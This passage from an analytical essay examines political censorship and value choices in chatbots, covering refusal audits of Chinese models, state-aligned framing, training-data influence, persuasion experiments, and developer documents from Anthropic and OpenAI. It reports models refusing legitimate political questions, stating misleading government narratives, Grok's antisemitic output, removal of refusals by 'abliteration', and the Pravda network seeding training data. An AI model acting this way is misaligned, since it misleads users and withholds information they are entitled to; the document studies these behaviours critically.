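They first asked the questions again in English. If Chinese training text were the whole cause, the Chinese models should have refused much less in English, because models draw more on text in the language they are using. The models refused less in English, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese and American models.

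Pan and Xu then looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics, such as regulations and historical events that people in China may discuss. They checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information on each. The Chinese models refused questions on these topics far less often than questions in the full set, and the gap with the American models narrowed. A model that was weak or prone to refusing in general should have had trouble with these topics too.

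The two tests make training text a less likely explanation but don't rule it out. Waight and colleagues found that training a model on Chinese state news also affected its answers in English, so asking in English doesn't fully remove the influence of Chinese text. Censors have also removed material on the topics where the gap was widest. But missing text seems to explain ignorance better than refusal, because a model that has never read about a protest is more likely to invent an answer than to decline to give one.

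Pan and Xu say they haven't shown that regulation caused the refusals. They compared different models at particular moments, and nobody can observe how DeepSeek's model would have behaved without the Measures. ChatGLM allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because the audited version came out before the Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused least of the four. But it is only one model, and its academic origins may explain its lower refusal rate just as well.

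The regulator's statements give better evidence of a causal link. Its report on an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, which Pan and Xu quote, describes how BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and how the company 360 became better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. An agency has reasons to exaggerate its success, but these companies very likely made some changes. The report doesn't show how much of the 60 percent or the 36 percent comes from such changes.

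### The same request about a different country

Experiments within a single model avoid comparing companies that differ in many other ways. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran two such experiments on ten American, Chinese and other open models. In one, they changed only whether a political request concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. A request for help organising a march, for example, would be worded identically except for the name of the place.

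The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. General caution about marches can't explain this, because it would also make a model refuse to help with a march in Canada.

The other experiment drew on a 2013 finding by Gary King, Pan and Margaret Roberts that censors on Chinese social media often left harsh criticism of the government alone but removed posts that could bring people together. Liu, Yu and colleagues varied whether a request could help people organise and, separately, whether it favoured or opposed the government. Whether it could help people organise had the larger effect on refusals. The Chinese models refused requests about organising more often even when the event was peaceful and supported the government.

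The models also refused some plain criticism that couldn't have organised anyone, although they could tell criticism and organising apart. In this they seem stricter than the censors on social media. Liu, Yu and colleagues had predicted this from the companies' incentives. A government benefits from tolerating complaints because they reveal which local officials are corrupt, but a company that leaves a complaint up takes a risk and gains nothing. The result fits the worry that vague rules make companies suppress more than the state needs.

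Changing the country in a question is better than an audit at showing that refusals follow a political line. When Liu, Yu and colleagues compared average refusals on political requests by the models' country of origin, the result depended on which models they included. But the experiments can't show how the models came to follow that line, because the rules, the training text and a company's own decisions all shape the finished product, and changing the country doesn't separate their effects.

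### Official framing in place of refusal

Refusal is the easiest kind of censorship to count, but it may be becoming less important. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty and distinguished "hard" censorship, in which a model won't engage, from "soft" censorship, in which it evades or deflects. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that the Chinese models shifted towards deflection when requests were in Chinese. Some models go further and state the government's position as fact.

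The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards institute, asks models politically sensitive questions and counts how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points their answers agree with. In September 2025 CAISI reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. The test used 190 questions in English and Chinese, according to iHLS, a technology news site. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates for DeepSeek V3.1 as 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

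Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, about as many as those of DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7 percent in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. The rise from 12 to 26 percent isn't a trend, because CAISI enlarged the question set between the two tests. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost and gives no censorship score.

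CAISI has an interest in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan instructed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates". Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reports that the State and Commerce Departments had been running similar tests, and that an official said the government might publish them to warn people about ideologically slanted AI. But CAISI also published figures showing that Americans who use Kimi in English will see few of the party's talking points, which weakens the warning. An agency that only wanted to alarm people could have left those figures out.

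Other testers have interests too. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) comes from Taiwan AI Labs, a research institute in a territory that China claims. It warns that balanced-looking answers can contain Chinese state talking points that readers unfamiliar with them won't notice. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign propaganda, paid for *Guided Intelligence*, a report by the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media. In it, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of them built on Chinese originals, and found none completely free of official guidance. They looked for propaganda techniques in individual answers, so their work shows what the guidance looks like but not how common it is.

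Researchers can tell whether framing is replacing refusal only by measuring both in successive versions of the same product. *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), by the China Media Project, suggested such a shift at DeepSeek. According to data it cited from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai, R1-0528, from May 2025, was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled version up to then. That version consistently answered sensitive questions about China with template responses in the style of state media.

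The most systematic test is *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested nine models that can describe pictures, seven of them Chinese. They asked in Chinese and English about a main set of 200 images on subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the 2019 Hong Kong protests. They scored refusal separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning an answer that advances the government's account. If a model calls the famous photograph of a man blocking tanks in 1989 "a military parade", it hasn't refused, so a search for apologies would count the answer as normal.

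Including further tests, the study covered 21,708 answers. Across four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen, refusals fell while official framing rose. The framing was most common when the researchers asked a model to introduce a person or event by name, without an image; it appeared in 36.5 percent of those answers. The Chinese models used official framing 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the two other models, depending on who scored the answers.

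The language of the question also mattered for every model, including the two from outside China. Asking in Chinese rather than English roughly tripled the odds of official framing, so a model that used it in one answer in ten in English would use it in about one in four in Chinese. Since the non-Chinese models showed the same effect, a mandate on Chinese developers can't be its only cause.

There is reason for caution about the Qwen result because it comes from one company's small models, and the four generations also differ in size, with the last differing in basic design. Two American language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored the answers, and a model's judgments of slant can reflect its makers' views. However, their labels matched the majority of three human experts on 89 percent of a sample of 200 answers.

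The trend also fits China's technical standards, which limit refusals as well as banned content. But framing hasn't replaced refusal everywhere. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek V4 Flash either refused sensitive questions or gave answers that flattered China.

### Whether the restrictions travel with the model

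A local product built on a Chinese model will expose the student in Nairobi to Chinese restrictions only if they are in the model's weights, not just in the software around the Chinese developer's own service.

The evidence conflicts on whether censorship is built into a model's weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to DeepSeek-R1 and measured how far its answers differed from those of other models. R1 stood out in all ten categories, but the copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not, which suggests that the restrictions were largely outside the weights. The comparison models were mostly Western, and the paper notes that others might have given a different result. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, by contrast, cites work in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models that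 other developers trained on its outputs, which points to the weights. The gap that Liu, Yu and colleagues found between requests about China and requests about other places also appeared in open-weight models.

Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs, doesn't always pass on the original model's restrictions. CTGT, an American company that sells distilled models, trained one on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested both on 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a similar one that didn't mention it. According to Albergotti, DeepSeek's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's was that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

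CTGT designed its model for financial reasoning, so the training examples may have had little to do with Chinese politics. That wouldn't guarantee a model free of censorship, since in the experiments with Democratic and Republican survey answers, a political lean could pass through outputs on unrelated tasks. CTGT tested one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship didn't carry over.

Removing refusals may also leave the framing in place. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, developers released "abliterated" versions with the tendency to refuse removed. Colville and colleagues found official guidance in those versions' answers too. A company in Kenya that tests only for refusals could therefore wrongly conclude that its model was neutral.

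### When the state writes the training text

Unlike comparisons of finished models, training experiments can separate the effect of a mandate from the effect of the training text, because researchers choose what a model is trained on and keep everything else the same. In the clearest example, Waight and colleagues trained a model on scripted news articles. These shifted the model more than other Chinese text did, even news about the same events, so language and subject alone can't explain the change. The result held when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model.

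The experiment shows one way a state can influence a model, but not how much commercial models have been influenced this way. Companies don't publish their training data. A few thousand articles at the end of a small model's training may also affect the model more than the same articles would if they were scattered through trillions of words.

Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same process in commercial products. They gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state-coordinated media and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases correctly, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web, so they had probably seen this material in training. State-coordinated text is a small part of the Chinese documents in CulturaX overall, but its share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent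 among those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, which makes the result less surprising.

If this text influences commercial models, they should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. To test this, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which language each question had been asked in, picked the answer more favourable to the government. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75 percent of the time. On questions that had nothing to do with China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance.

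The effect was stronger in larger models. With a language model as judge, the answer to the Chinese question won 69 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88 percent for the larger Claude Opus. These are old models, but Waight and colleagues repeated the test with newer ones when they published and found the same pattern. It also appeared with questions real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

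They then compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. This is a correlation, and such countries differ from others in many ways besides their media.

The American models in these tests were under no Chinese mandate, which complicates the case against mandates. Part of the slant in a Chinese model would probably remain if China repealed Article 4, because the newspapers would still print the scripted articles. But this does little to help defenders of the mandate, since the same state directs the newspapers. The state's influence is also harder to see in a model's answers than in the People's Daily, whose readers know who publishes it. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton SPIA (2026), his university's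 school of public affairs, that language models "separate the message from the messenger".

Some propagandists appear to be trying to use this route. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pages. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, concludes in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the network almost certainly exists to influence language models. DFRLab found the network's pages in Common Crawl, the web archive from which developers take much of their training text. This doesn't prove that the pages changed any model's answers, since developers filter the archive before they use it.

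### What a slanted chatbot does to its users

A slanted answer does political harm only if it affects the people who read it. Researchers test for such effects by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked to a liberal, a conservative or a neutral chatbot without being told which. The neutral chatbot declined to take a stance on 76 percent of the questions in a standard political test, the conservative one on 6 percent and the liberal one on none.

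In one task, the participants gave their opinions on little-known subjects, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, before and after talking to the chatbot. In another, they played a mayor dividing money among public services. They showed the chatbot a draft budget, read its comments and submitted a final version. In both tasks people moved towards the chatbot's political slant, even when they belonged to the opposite party.

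Fisher and colleagues also found that people who knew more about AI changed their opinions somewhat less, but this is only a correlation, since that knowledge was not randomly assigned. The choice of topics also matters, because people have weak opinions about covenant marriage and can change them easily, whereas a Chinese user who asks about Taiwan has probably heard the official answer since primary school.

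*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to everyday use by testing whether people absorb a model's views while using it to inform themselves. In its survey experiment, each American respondent answered questions on several topics, some with a chat box and some without, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers under both conditions. The respondents never learned which model they had or which way it leaned. The paper concludes that the models influenced their attitudes. It also points out that a model can be liberal on average but conservative on climate change, so a researcher who knows only the average may predict the wrong direction of influence.

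The largest effects come from chatbots instructed to persuade. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American election. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points. These chatbots argued openly, whereas one that quietly leaves out a protest makes no argument. It might therefore persuade less in one conversation, but the user also has no claim to dispute.

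Most such studies measure opinions within minutes of the conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, followed up with some of them a month later. Between 36 and 42 percent of a conversation's original effect remained after that month without further contact.

All these experiments took place in countries with competing parties and a free press, where participants could look up the other side afterwards. If every lawful chatbot and newspaper gives the same account, the effect may not fade, and people talk to chatbots many times rather than once. But people who live with censorship may learn to discount official sources, or may already hold the official view, which would leave a chatbot little to change. The experiments can't show which is closer to the truth in China.

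### From one conversation to a whole population

A mandate would entrench censorship only if it kept a population's beliefs in place for years by blocking information that might change them. None of the audits or experiments on chatbots measures this effect. The audits test only models, and the experiments on users last a month at most.

The nearest evidence comes from a study of the Chinese internet before chatbots. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting past the government's internet blocks and followed them for 18 months. Access alone changed very little, because most students didn't use it to read about politics. Students who were also given a temporary incentive to read foreign news kept reading it after the incentive ended, and their knowledge, political attitudes and plans showed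 substantial, lasting changes.

This result counts partly against entrenchment, since years of censorship hadn't made the students unable or unwilling to change their minds. But it also shows that censorship can last even when a way around it is free, because people don't look for what they don't know they are missing. A chatbot could weaken or strengthen this effect. Someone who asks for the history of a square before a visit might learn about the protest there without looking for it, as long as the chatbot is allowed to mention it. If it isn't, she gets an account of the architecture and has no reason to ask again.

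Students at Beijing universities aren't typical of China, and using a tool to reach foreign news takes more effort than asking a chatbot. A comparable study of mandates would give some people in a censored country an unrestricted chatbot and others the ordinary one, then compare their beliefs a year or two later. Such a study would be hard to run legally in China, where the mandate is strongest.

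## Whether developers impose values just as much

Defenders of state mandates can argue that developers impose values just as much as states do, so anyone who objects to the state should also object to the companies. American companies choose values for their chatbots, and no electorate approved those choices. This is easy to overlook because audits of Chinese chatbots usually compare them with American ones, which makes it easy to treat the American answers as free of interference.

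### The case against the companies

Ball and Hackemann write that a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, make alignment choices for users everywhere. They cite a Reuters survey of six countries in which the share of people using generative AI weekly rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025.

Suppose a nurse in Lima asks an American chatbot whether euthanasia is ever right. A team in San Francisco has influenced which considerations the answer will emphasise. The nurse didn't vote for the company's board and can't vote for the American politicians who could regulate it. A Peruvian law on chatbots would give her more of a say, because she can vote for Peru's Congress.

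Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, gave an official version of the retort in 2024 at Digital Almaty, a technology forum in Kazakhstan. He said that GigaChat, the chatbot of the Russian bank Sber, and the Western ChatGPT in effect contain different pictures of the world and different ideas of good and bad. He concluded that critical fields such as science, medicine and industry should use models that serve the nation's own interests. Albert Bikbov's column for the news agency Tatar-inform, *Искусственный, суверенный, свой* (2026), links the values check in Russia's new law to this way of thinking.

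Bikbov goes further than Mishustin. He calls Russian values the direct opposite of the positivism, or trust in observation and experiment alone, that he thinks dominates foreign models. But he expects that people may judge a certified model's scientific answers by how well they fit Russian values, and he leaves open how useful such a model will be. That doubt seems reasonable, because a doctor needs the correct dose of insulin whatever worldview her chatbot reflects.

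Scholars make a similar complaint without drawing Mishustin's conclusion. Smart and colleagues write that technology companies advertise alignment as a benefit to humanity without acknowledging how much human lives differ. The European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives. According to Smart and colleagues, it chose them because Anthropic claimed its training method aligns models with values, although nobody had independently evaluated the method.

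Some people who say that developers impose values just as much only want critics of state mandates to be consistent. Others want to show that the state may set a chatbot's values because companies already do. Both groups need evidence that developers build in contested values. To support "just as much", they also need evidence that developers do this to a similar degree as states, with similar effects on users.

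### Nearly 4,000 short biographies

The broadest evidence that models differ by origin comes from *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, by Maarten Buyl, Tijl De Bie and colleagues, most of them at Ghent University. Earlier researchers mostly gave models political questionnaires, but a model's answers can change with the wording of a question or the order of the options. Buyl and colleagues instead asked 19 models from eight countries to describe 3,991 politically relevant people.

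They started from a database of almost 89,000 notable people. They kept those who were born after 1850, hadn't died before 1920, and had a Wikipedia summary in each of the six official UN languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They then chose the most prominent of these, with a lower bar for politicians than for physicists, and included every remaining social activist and diplomat.

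The researchers asked a model to tell them about a person, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets in 2013. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description, attributed it to "someone", and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Claude's description of him was rated neutral. They did this in each of the six languages that a model supported.

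They labelled each person with political positions, using 61 tags adapted from a scheme for coding party manifestos. They then compared the average scores different groups of models gave people with the same tag. Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights, and relatively critical of people associated with nationalisation and Marxism. Russian models were relatively favourable to advocates of nationalisation and Marxism. Models from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia differed most from the rest.

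The contrast was sharper when Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The people the American models described much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models described more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

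Mishustin's observation therefore has some support. GigaChat was one of the three Russian models in the test. The differences appeared well before Russia passed its law on values, so a country's models can differ from foreign ones without a formal mandate.

The language of the question also affected the answers, even within one model. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) mentions similar work from the MIT Sloan School of Management, in which models put more weight on relationships and context when researchers wrote to them in Chinese than in English. So an American company doesn't export exactly the same values to everyone. But this may make little difference to the nurse in Lima, because in Buyl and colleagues' results the answers in Spanish correlated strongly with those in English.

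American companies didn't all build the same values into their models. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Meta's models resembled Gemini, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's resembled Grok.

These results show that Western models contain contested values, but not that Western developers impose values as much as states do. Buyl and colleagues centred the scores, so each one shows whether a group of models was more or less favourable than the average of the groups. If Western models score above the average on minority rights and Chinese models score below it, nobody can tell which group is further from a fair description. The researchers deliberately avoided that question because they doubt anyone can define a neutral position from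 which to measure.

The method also measures the tone of chatbots' answers better than their refusals to answer. Buyl and colleagues checked the descriptions against Wikipedia summaries and filtered out poor responses, so a chatbot's refusal to discuss a dissident presumably didn't count as a negative view of him. Chinese models refuse political questions far more often than American ones, and a study of completed descriptions will miss much of that difference.

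The study, since published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, covers models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 1.5. Developers have since released newer models, and the positions of individual companies may have changed. The sample also has too many Westerners, especially Americans, and too few Africans. Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify what caused the differences, because most companies reveal too little about how they build their models. De Bie told Dolan that each effect may be fairly small, but the total could be substantial when so many people use these systems.

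Many tests of political bias place models on a left-right scale, which can hide values that both sides in one country share. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice between democracy and authoritarianism as a separate dimension. An American developer could balance Democrats against Republicans perfectly and still build in a preference for elections that most Americans wouldn't notice but a Chinese official would.

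### What two companies publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic published its document for Claude in January 2026. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Several Claude models commented on drafts and supplied some first-draft text. Anthropic also lists 17 outsiders who gave detailed comments, including a bishop, a priest and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped develop the proposal to weigh moral theories by their probability. These outsiders hold a range of views, but nobody elected them to represent Claude's users.

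Askell and colleagues want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. By default, it should give balanced information, avoid volunteering political opinions, and make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. A business that builds a product on Claude can turn off the default balance, for example in an app for debate practice.

The document takes positions on ethics that many people would dispute. It lists the welfare of all sentient beings among the considerations Claude should weigh, and a cattle farmer who asks for help with his accounts may think a chatbot has no business weighing it. Anthropic admits that its approach is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions". Where neutrality isn't possible or desirable, it aims for judgments that large numbers of people can feel reasonably comfortable with.

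Anthropic expects to keep revising the text, including in important ways. It collects comments from Claude models and would like a more formal way to do so, but it sets out no comparable role for the public. Anthropic's official decision-making process settles disagreements about safety among the company, its business customers and its users. The text also requires Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". This limits what the company can ask of the model, although the company can rewrite the requirement.

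Claude's constitution isn't easy to read. Anthropic says it wrote mainly for Claude and preferred precision to accessibility, and it collapses parts of the web page that it expects to interest fewer people. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that this assumption about readers is neither obvious nor explained, and that Anthropic should have produced a more accessible version. The page's summary partly answers this objection. But one of the collapsed parts explains which of Claude's habits businesses and users can change, which is probably what an ordinary user most needs to know.

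OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves each update. OpenAI says that public criticism has led to many changes, and it has also asked the public for their views. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company has given up its copyright and planned to publish new versions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but it no longer announces every update in a blog post. Outsiders can therefore compare versions, but they may have to check for new ones themselves.

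OpenAI also offers a partial reply to the retort that developers impose values just as much. Its models follow a chain of command in which users can change many defaults. OpenAI prefers this to having the models decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because it would then be settling moral questions for everybody. Users can even override the default of objectivity, but only with an explicit instruction, so that the change is visible. China's Measures give users no such option. Still, OpenAI is at the top of the chain and decides which rules nobody else can change.

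OpenAI's examples show how hard it is to avoid taking sides. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the model to write one, and considers it a violation to start with ethical questions. It presents this as respect for the user's freedom. A health minister might reply that a product that kills many of its customers calls for at least one ethical question, and that ruling it out is a moral choice.

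Neither document guarantees how a model will answer. OpenAI has published a set of tests to track how far its models depart from the Model Spec, and Anthropic says its document doesn't fully fit some of its specialised models. But a company is still much easier to criticise when it has said what it is trying to do.

### One owner and his chatbot

Elon Musk launched Grok, made by his company xAI, to counter what he saw as the liberal bias of products such as ChatGPT, according to an article in Rationale Magazine. Ball and Hackemann use Grok as their main example of a private owner who makes a model reflect his own politics. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and Grok's tone changed soon afterwards.

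In 2025 Grok also promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann treat this as a deliberate attempt to advance Musk's agenda, but xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions, so there is stronger evidence that Musk personally influenced the answers he openly promised to change. On either account, one person or a few people could change the answers of a chatbot used by millions without retraining it or consulting anyone outside the company.

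Later, after an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok produced antisemitic answers, praised Hitler and denied the death toll of the Holocaust. Ball and Hackemann call these side effects. A short instruction can change far more than its author intends, which is a good reason to have other people check it first.

Grok is the best example for people who argue that developers impose values just as much as states do. Even China's month of public comments was a better procedure than an owner's announcement that he will fix the answers he dislikes. But journalists reported on Grok's behaviour, critics condemned it, and people could compare its answers with those of other chatbots. Musk could change what Grok told people about South Africa, but he couldn't make Google or Anthropic change their models.

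Buyl and colleagues tested a version of Grok that predates the changes of 2025, so their results don't show how much those changes mattered. Grok's relatively nationalist position in their study must have had other causes.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The retort is right that developers also put contested values into chatbots. Anthropic's view of animals and OpenAI's view of tobacco are no more provable than the parliament's view of equality. A critic who objects when states do this but not when companies do needs to explain the difference.

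The most obvious difference is that a state can legally require every company to adopt its values, even if the company's owners and customers object, while a developer sets values only for its own products. If Anthropic decides that Claude should weigh the interests of animals, OpenAI can still ignore them. When China's regulator decides that a chatbot mustn't harm the nation's image, every chatbot service offered to the public has to comply or risk suspension.

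A mandate also doesn't remove the company's influence. Buyl and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable than other Chinese models to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, whereas Baidu's model was more favourable to people associated with central planning. They suggest that Baidu designs for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one. Both companies were subject to the same Measures, so they probably still made choices within them. Users in China therefore get the company's values as well as the state's, so the fact that developers impose values is hardly an argument for the mandate.

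US law restricts the government more than it restricts companies. Ball and Hackemann think the Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering chatbots to censor information, while the First Amendment's free speech protections may to some extent cover a company that slants its own model. An American who dislikes Grok's politics may therefore have no legal complaint against xAI, but could have one against a government that ordered the same slant.

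She can use another model instead, and a chatbot's values are coercive only if people have no practical alternative to it. The differences between Gemini and Grok suggest that the choice is real, at least for an American who cares about the issues where they differ. The choice means less to someone who objects to what all American models share. The nurse in Lima might want a chatbot that gives more weight to family obligations than any of them does, and switching between them won't help her much.

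OpenAI expects competition to restrain the businesses that build on its models. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* quotes it as saying that businesses that are too restrictive with users "will be less competitive in an open market". That is plausible for the thousands of businesses that buy from OpenAI, since their customers can go elsewhere, but less so for OpenAI itself, which has few rivals of similar quality. Competition also corrects only what customers notice and dislike, and a chatbot may gain customers by flattering its users' political opinions.

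Anthropic and OpenAI have told the public more about the answers they want than China's regulator has about the questions a chatbot must refuse, but both companies publish voluntarily and could stop. According to Ball and Hackemann, companies often keep their training data and detailed alignment policies secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a published document matches the training. Ball and Hackemann want companies to give this material at least to independent auditors, and researchers to develop standard tests that work without a company's cooperation. An elected parliament is more open, because it has to publish its laws, and people can usually read the debates and see how each member voted. OpenAI's users can read the Model Spec, but they can't read the arguments of employees whose views were rejected.

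A company's values are harder to contest than an elected government's rules, but easier to contest than a censoring government's. Users can complain to the company or criticise it in public, but they have no right to a reasoned reply, and no court will hear a claim that Claude cares too much about animals. Someone under an elected government can often challenge a rule in court, and can campaign to repeal it. Someone under a censoring government may have neither option, and a chatbot may be forbidden to repeat her criticism of the rule.

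The ranking is similar for accountability, but only among a state's own citizens. An elected government must answer to its voters, while a company mainly has to satisfy its owners, its customers and the regulators where it operates. A censoring government with no competitive elections has to satisfy even fewer of the people it affects. The elected government loses its advantage abroad, because the nurse in Lima has no vote in Washington or Beijing. A Peruvian who pays OpenAI for a subscription may have slightly more influence over ChatGPT than over an American law about it.

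In their own test of legitimate power, Askell and colleagues have Claude ask whether someone gains or uses power through a fair process, whether that power is subject to checks such as courts, elections and a free press, and whether the person acts openly. The order to hide the protest fails on openness, and it weakens the checks by keeping information from voters. Anthropic is fairly open about its own power over Claude's values, but that power is less well checked, since no election applies to it.

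Anthropic also does well on process, but partly because it counts "building better products" as a fair way to gain power, which favors a company that sells products. A customer who picks Claude because it writes good code hasn't shown that she accepts Anthropic's view of ethics.

### What the retort gives the state

Even if companies did as badly as states on every point, that wouldn't give states the right to set a chatbot's values. The council doesn't gain a right to park in your drive just because your neighbour has no right to park there. A state needs its own source of authority, such as an equal vote or better results for the people who follow it.

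A defender of mandates can object that a chatbot, unlike a drive that can be left empty, has to express some values. If neither companies nor states have the authority to choose those values, nobody may build a chatbot, which is absurd.

A company doesn't need authority to give its chatbot values, though this objection assumes it does. A novelist needs only the freedom to publish, not authority over her readers, to put her moral views into a book, because nobody has to read it or agree with it. Similarly, Anthropic can give Claude a view of animals without claiming that anybody ought to accept it. A state that requires every chatbot to have that view claims much more, since it tells all developers what to do and leaves users without a lawful alternative.

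The comparison with the novelist weakens as a company becomes more dominant. If one chatbot were the only practical way to apply for a job or see a doctor, its maker's values would bind people whether they liked them or not. The maker would then need authority that it doesn't have. The retort is most convincing in this situation, which does give a government a reason to act.

But a reason to act doesn't determine what the government should do. De Bie compares chatbots with the press, which also can't avoid values. He told Dolan that liberal democracies responded by protecting press freedom, and he suggests something similar for AI, with rules that prevent monopolies but don't regulate the models' ideology. In *Who decides what AI is allowed to say?*, De Bie (2026) draws on John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644), which attacked an order requiring printers to get approval before publishing. The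 order came from Parliament rather than the king, so Milton was arguing against a body with some claim to represent the people. Printers had their own opinions and interests, but Milton didn't think this entitled Parliament to license their books.

The comparison with newspapers has limits. A newspaper's readers usually know its politics and can all see the same page, whereas a chatbot answers each person privately. There were also more newspapers than there are leading chatbots. These differences justify stricter rules for AI companies than for newspapers, for example on disclosure and market power, but they don't obviously justify a government list of correct opinions, which would give people even fewer views to compare.

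Buyl and colleagues recommend that regulators prevent monopolies and require transparency about design choices that affect a model's ideology. They think governments may also support local models, particularly where a country's main language has little training text. Developers could make models whose values users can adjust.

Mishustin's worry about GigaChat and ChatGPT is a better argument for these measures than for a general mandate. He was talking about critical fields such as medicine, and a government may choose the tools for its own hospitals much as a company chooses its suppliers. It can also pay for a chatbot that reflects the country's traditions and let people decide whether to use it. It can do both without controlling the output of other chatbots.

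Peru's Congress could do the same for the nurse in Lima by requiring American companies to explain in Spanish which values they train into their models, and by funding a model that also works well in Quechua. Its right to do so would come from the Peruvians who elected it, and would be just as strong if the team in San Francisco had chosen its model's values perfectly.

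## Whether an AI system can be neutral

If a chatbot took no side on contested questions, nobody would need the right to choose its values, and the nurse in Lima could stop worrying about whether a company or a parliament had chosen them. The American government says it wants neutral models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of how close theirs come to neutrality. But a chatbot can be neutral in one sense and favour a side in another, so whether neutrality would end the argument over who chooses its values depends on which sense is meant.

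### Procedure, aim and effect

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished three senses of neutrality. A procedure is neutral if it settles a question without relying on any contested value. Tossing a coin comes close, though it assumes that both sides deserve the same chance. A policy is neutral in aim if nobody intends it to favour one religion, philosophy or way of life over another. It is neutral in effect if it doesn't help one of them gain followers.

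Suppose a developer who doesn't want to help either side trains a chatbot to give the arguments for and against religious schools whenever a parent asks about them. The chatbot is neutral in aim but not in effect, because most of the parents who ask were already planning to choose a religious school, and a few change their minds after reading objections they had never heard.

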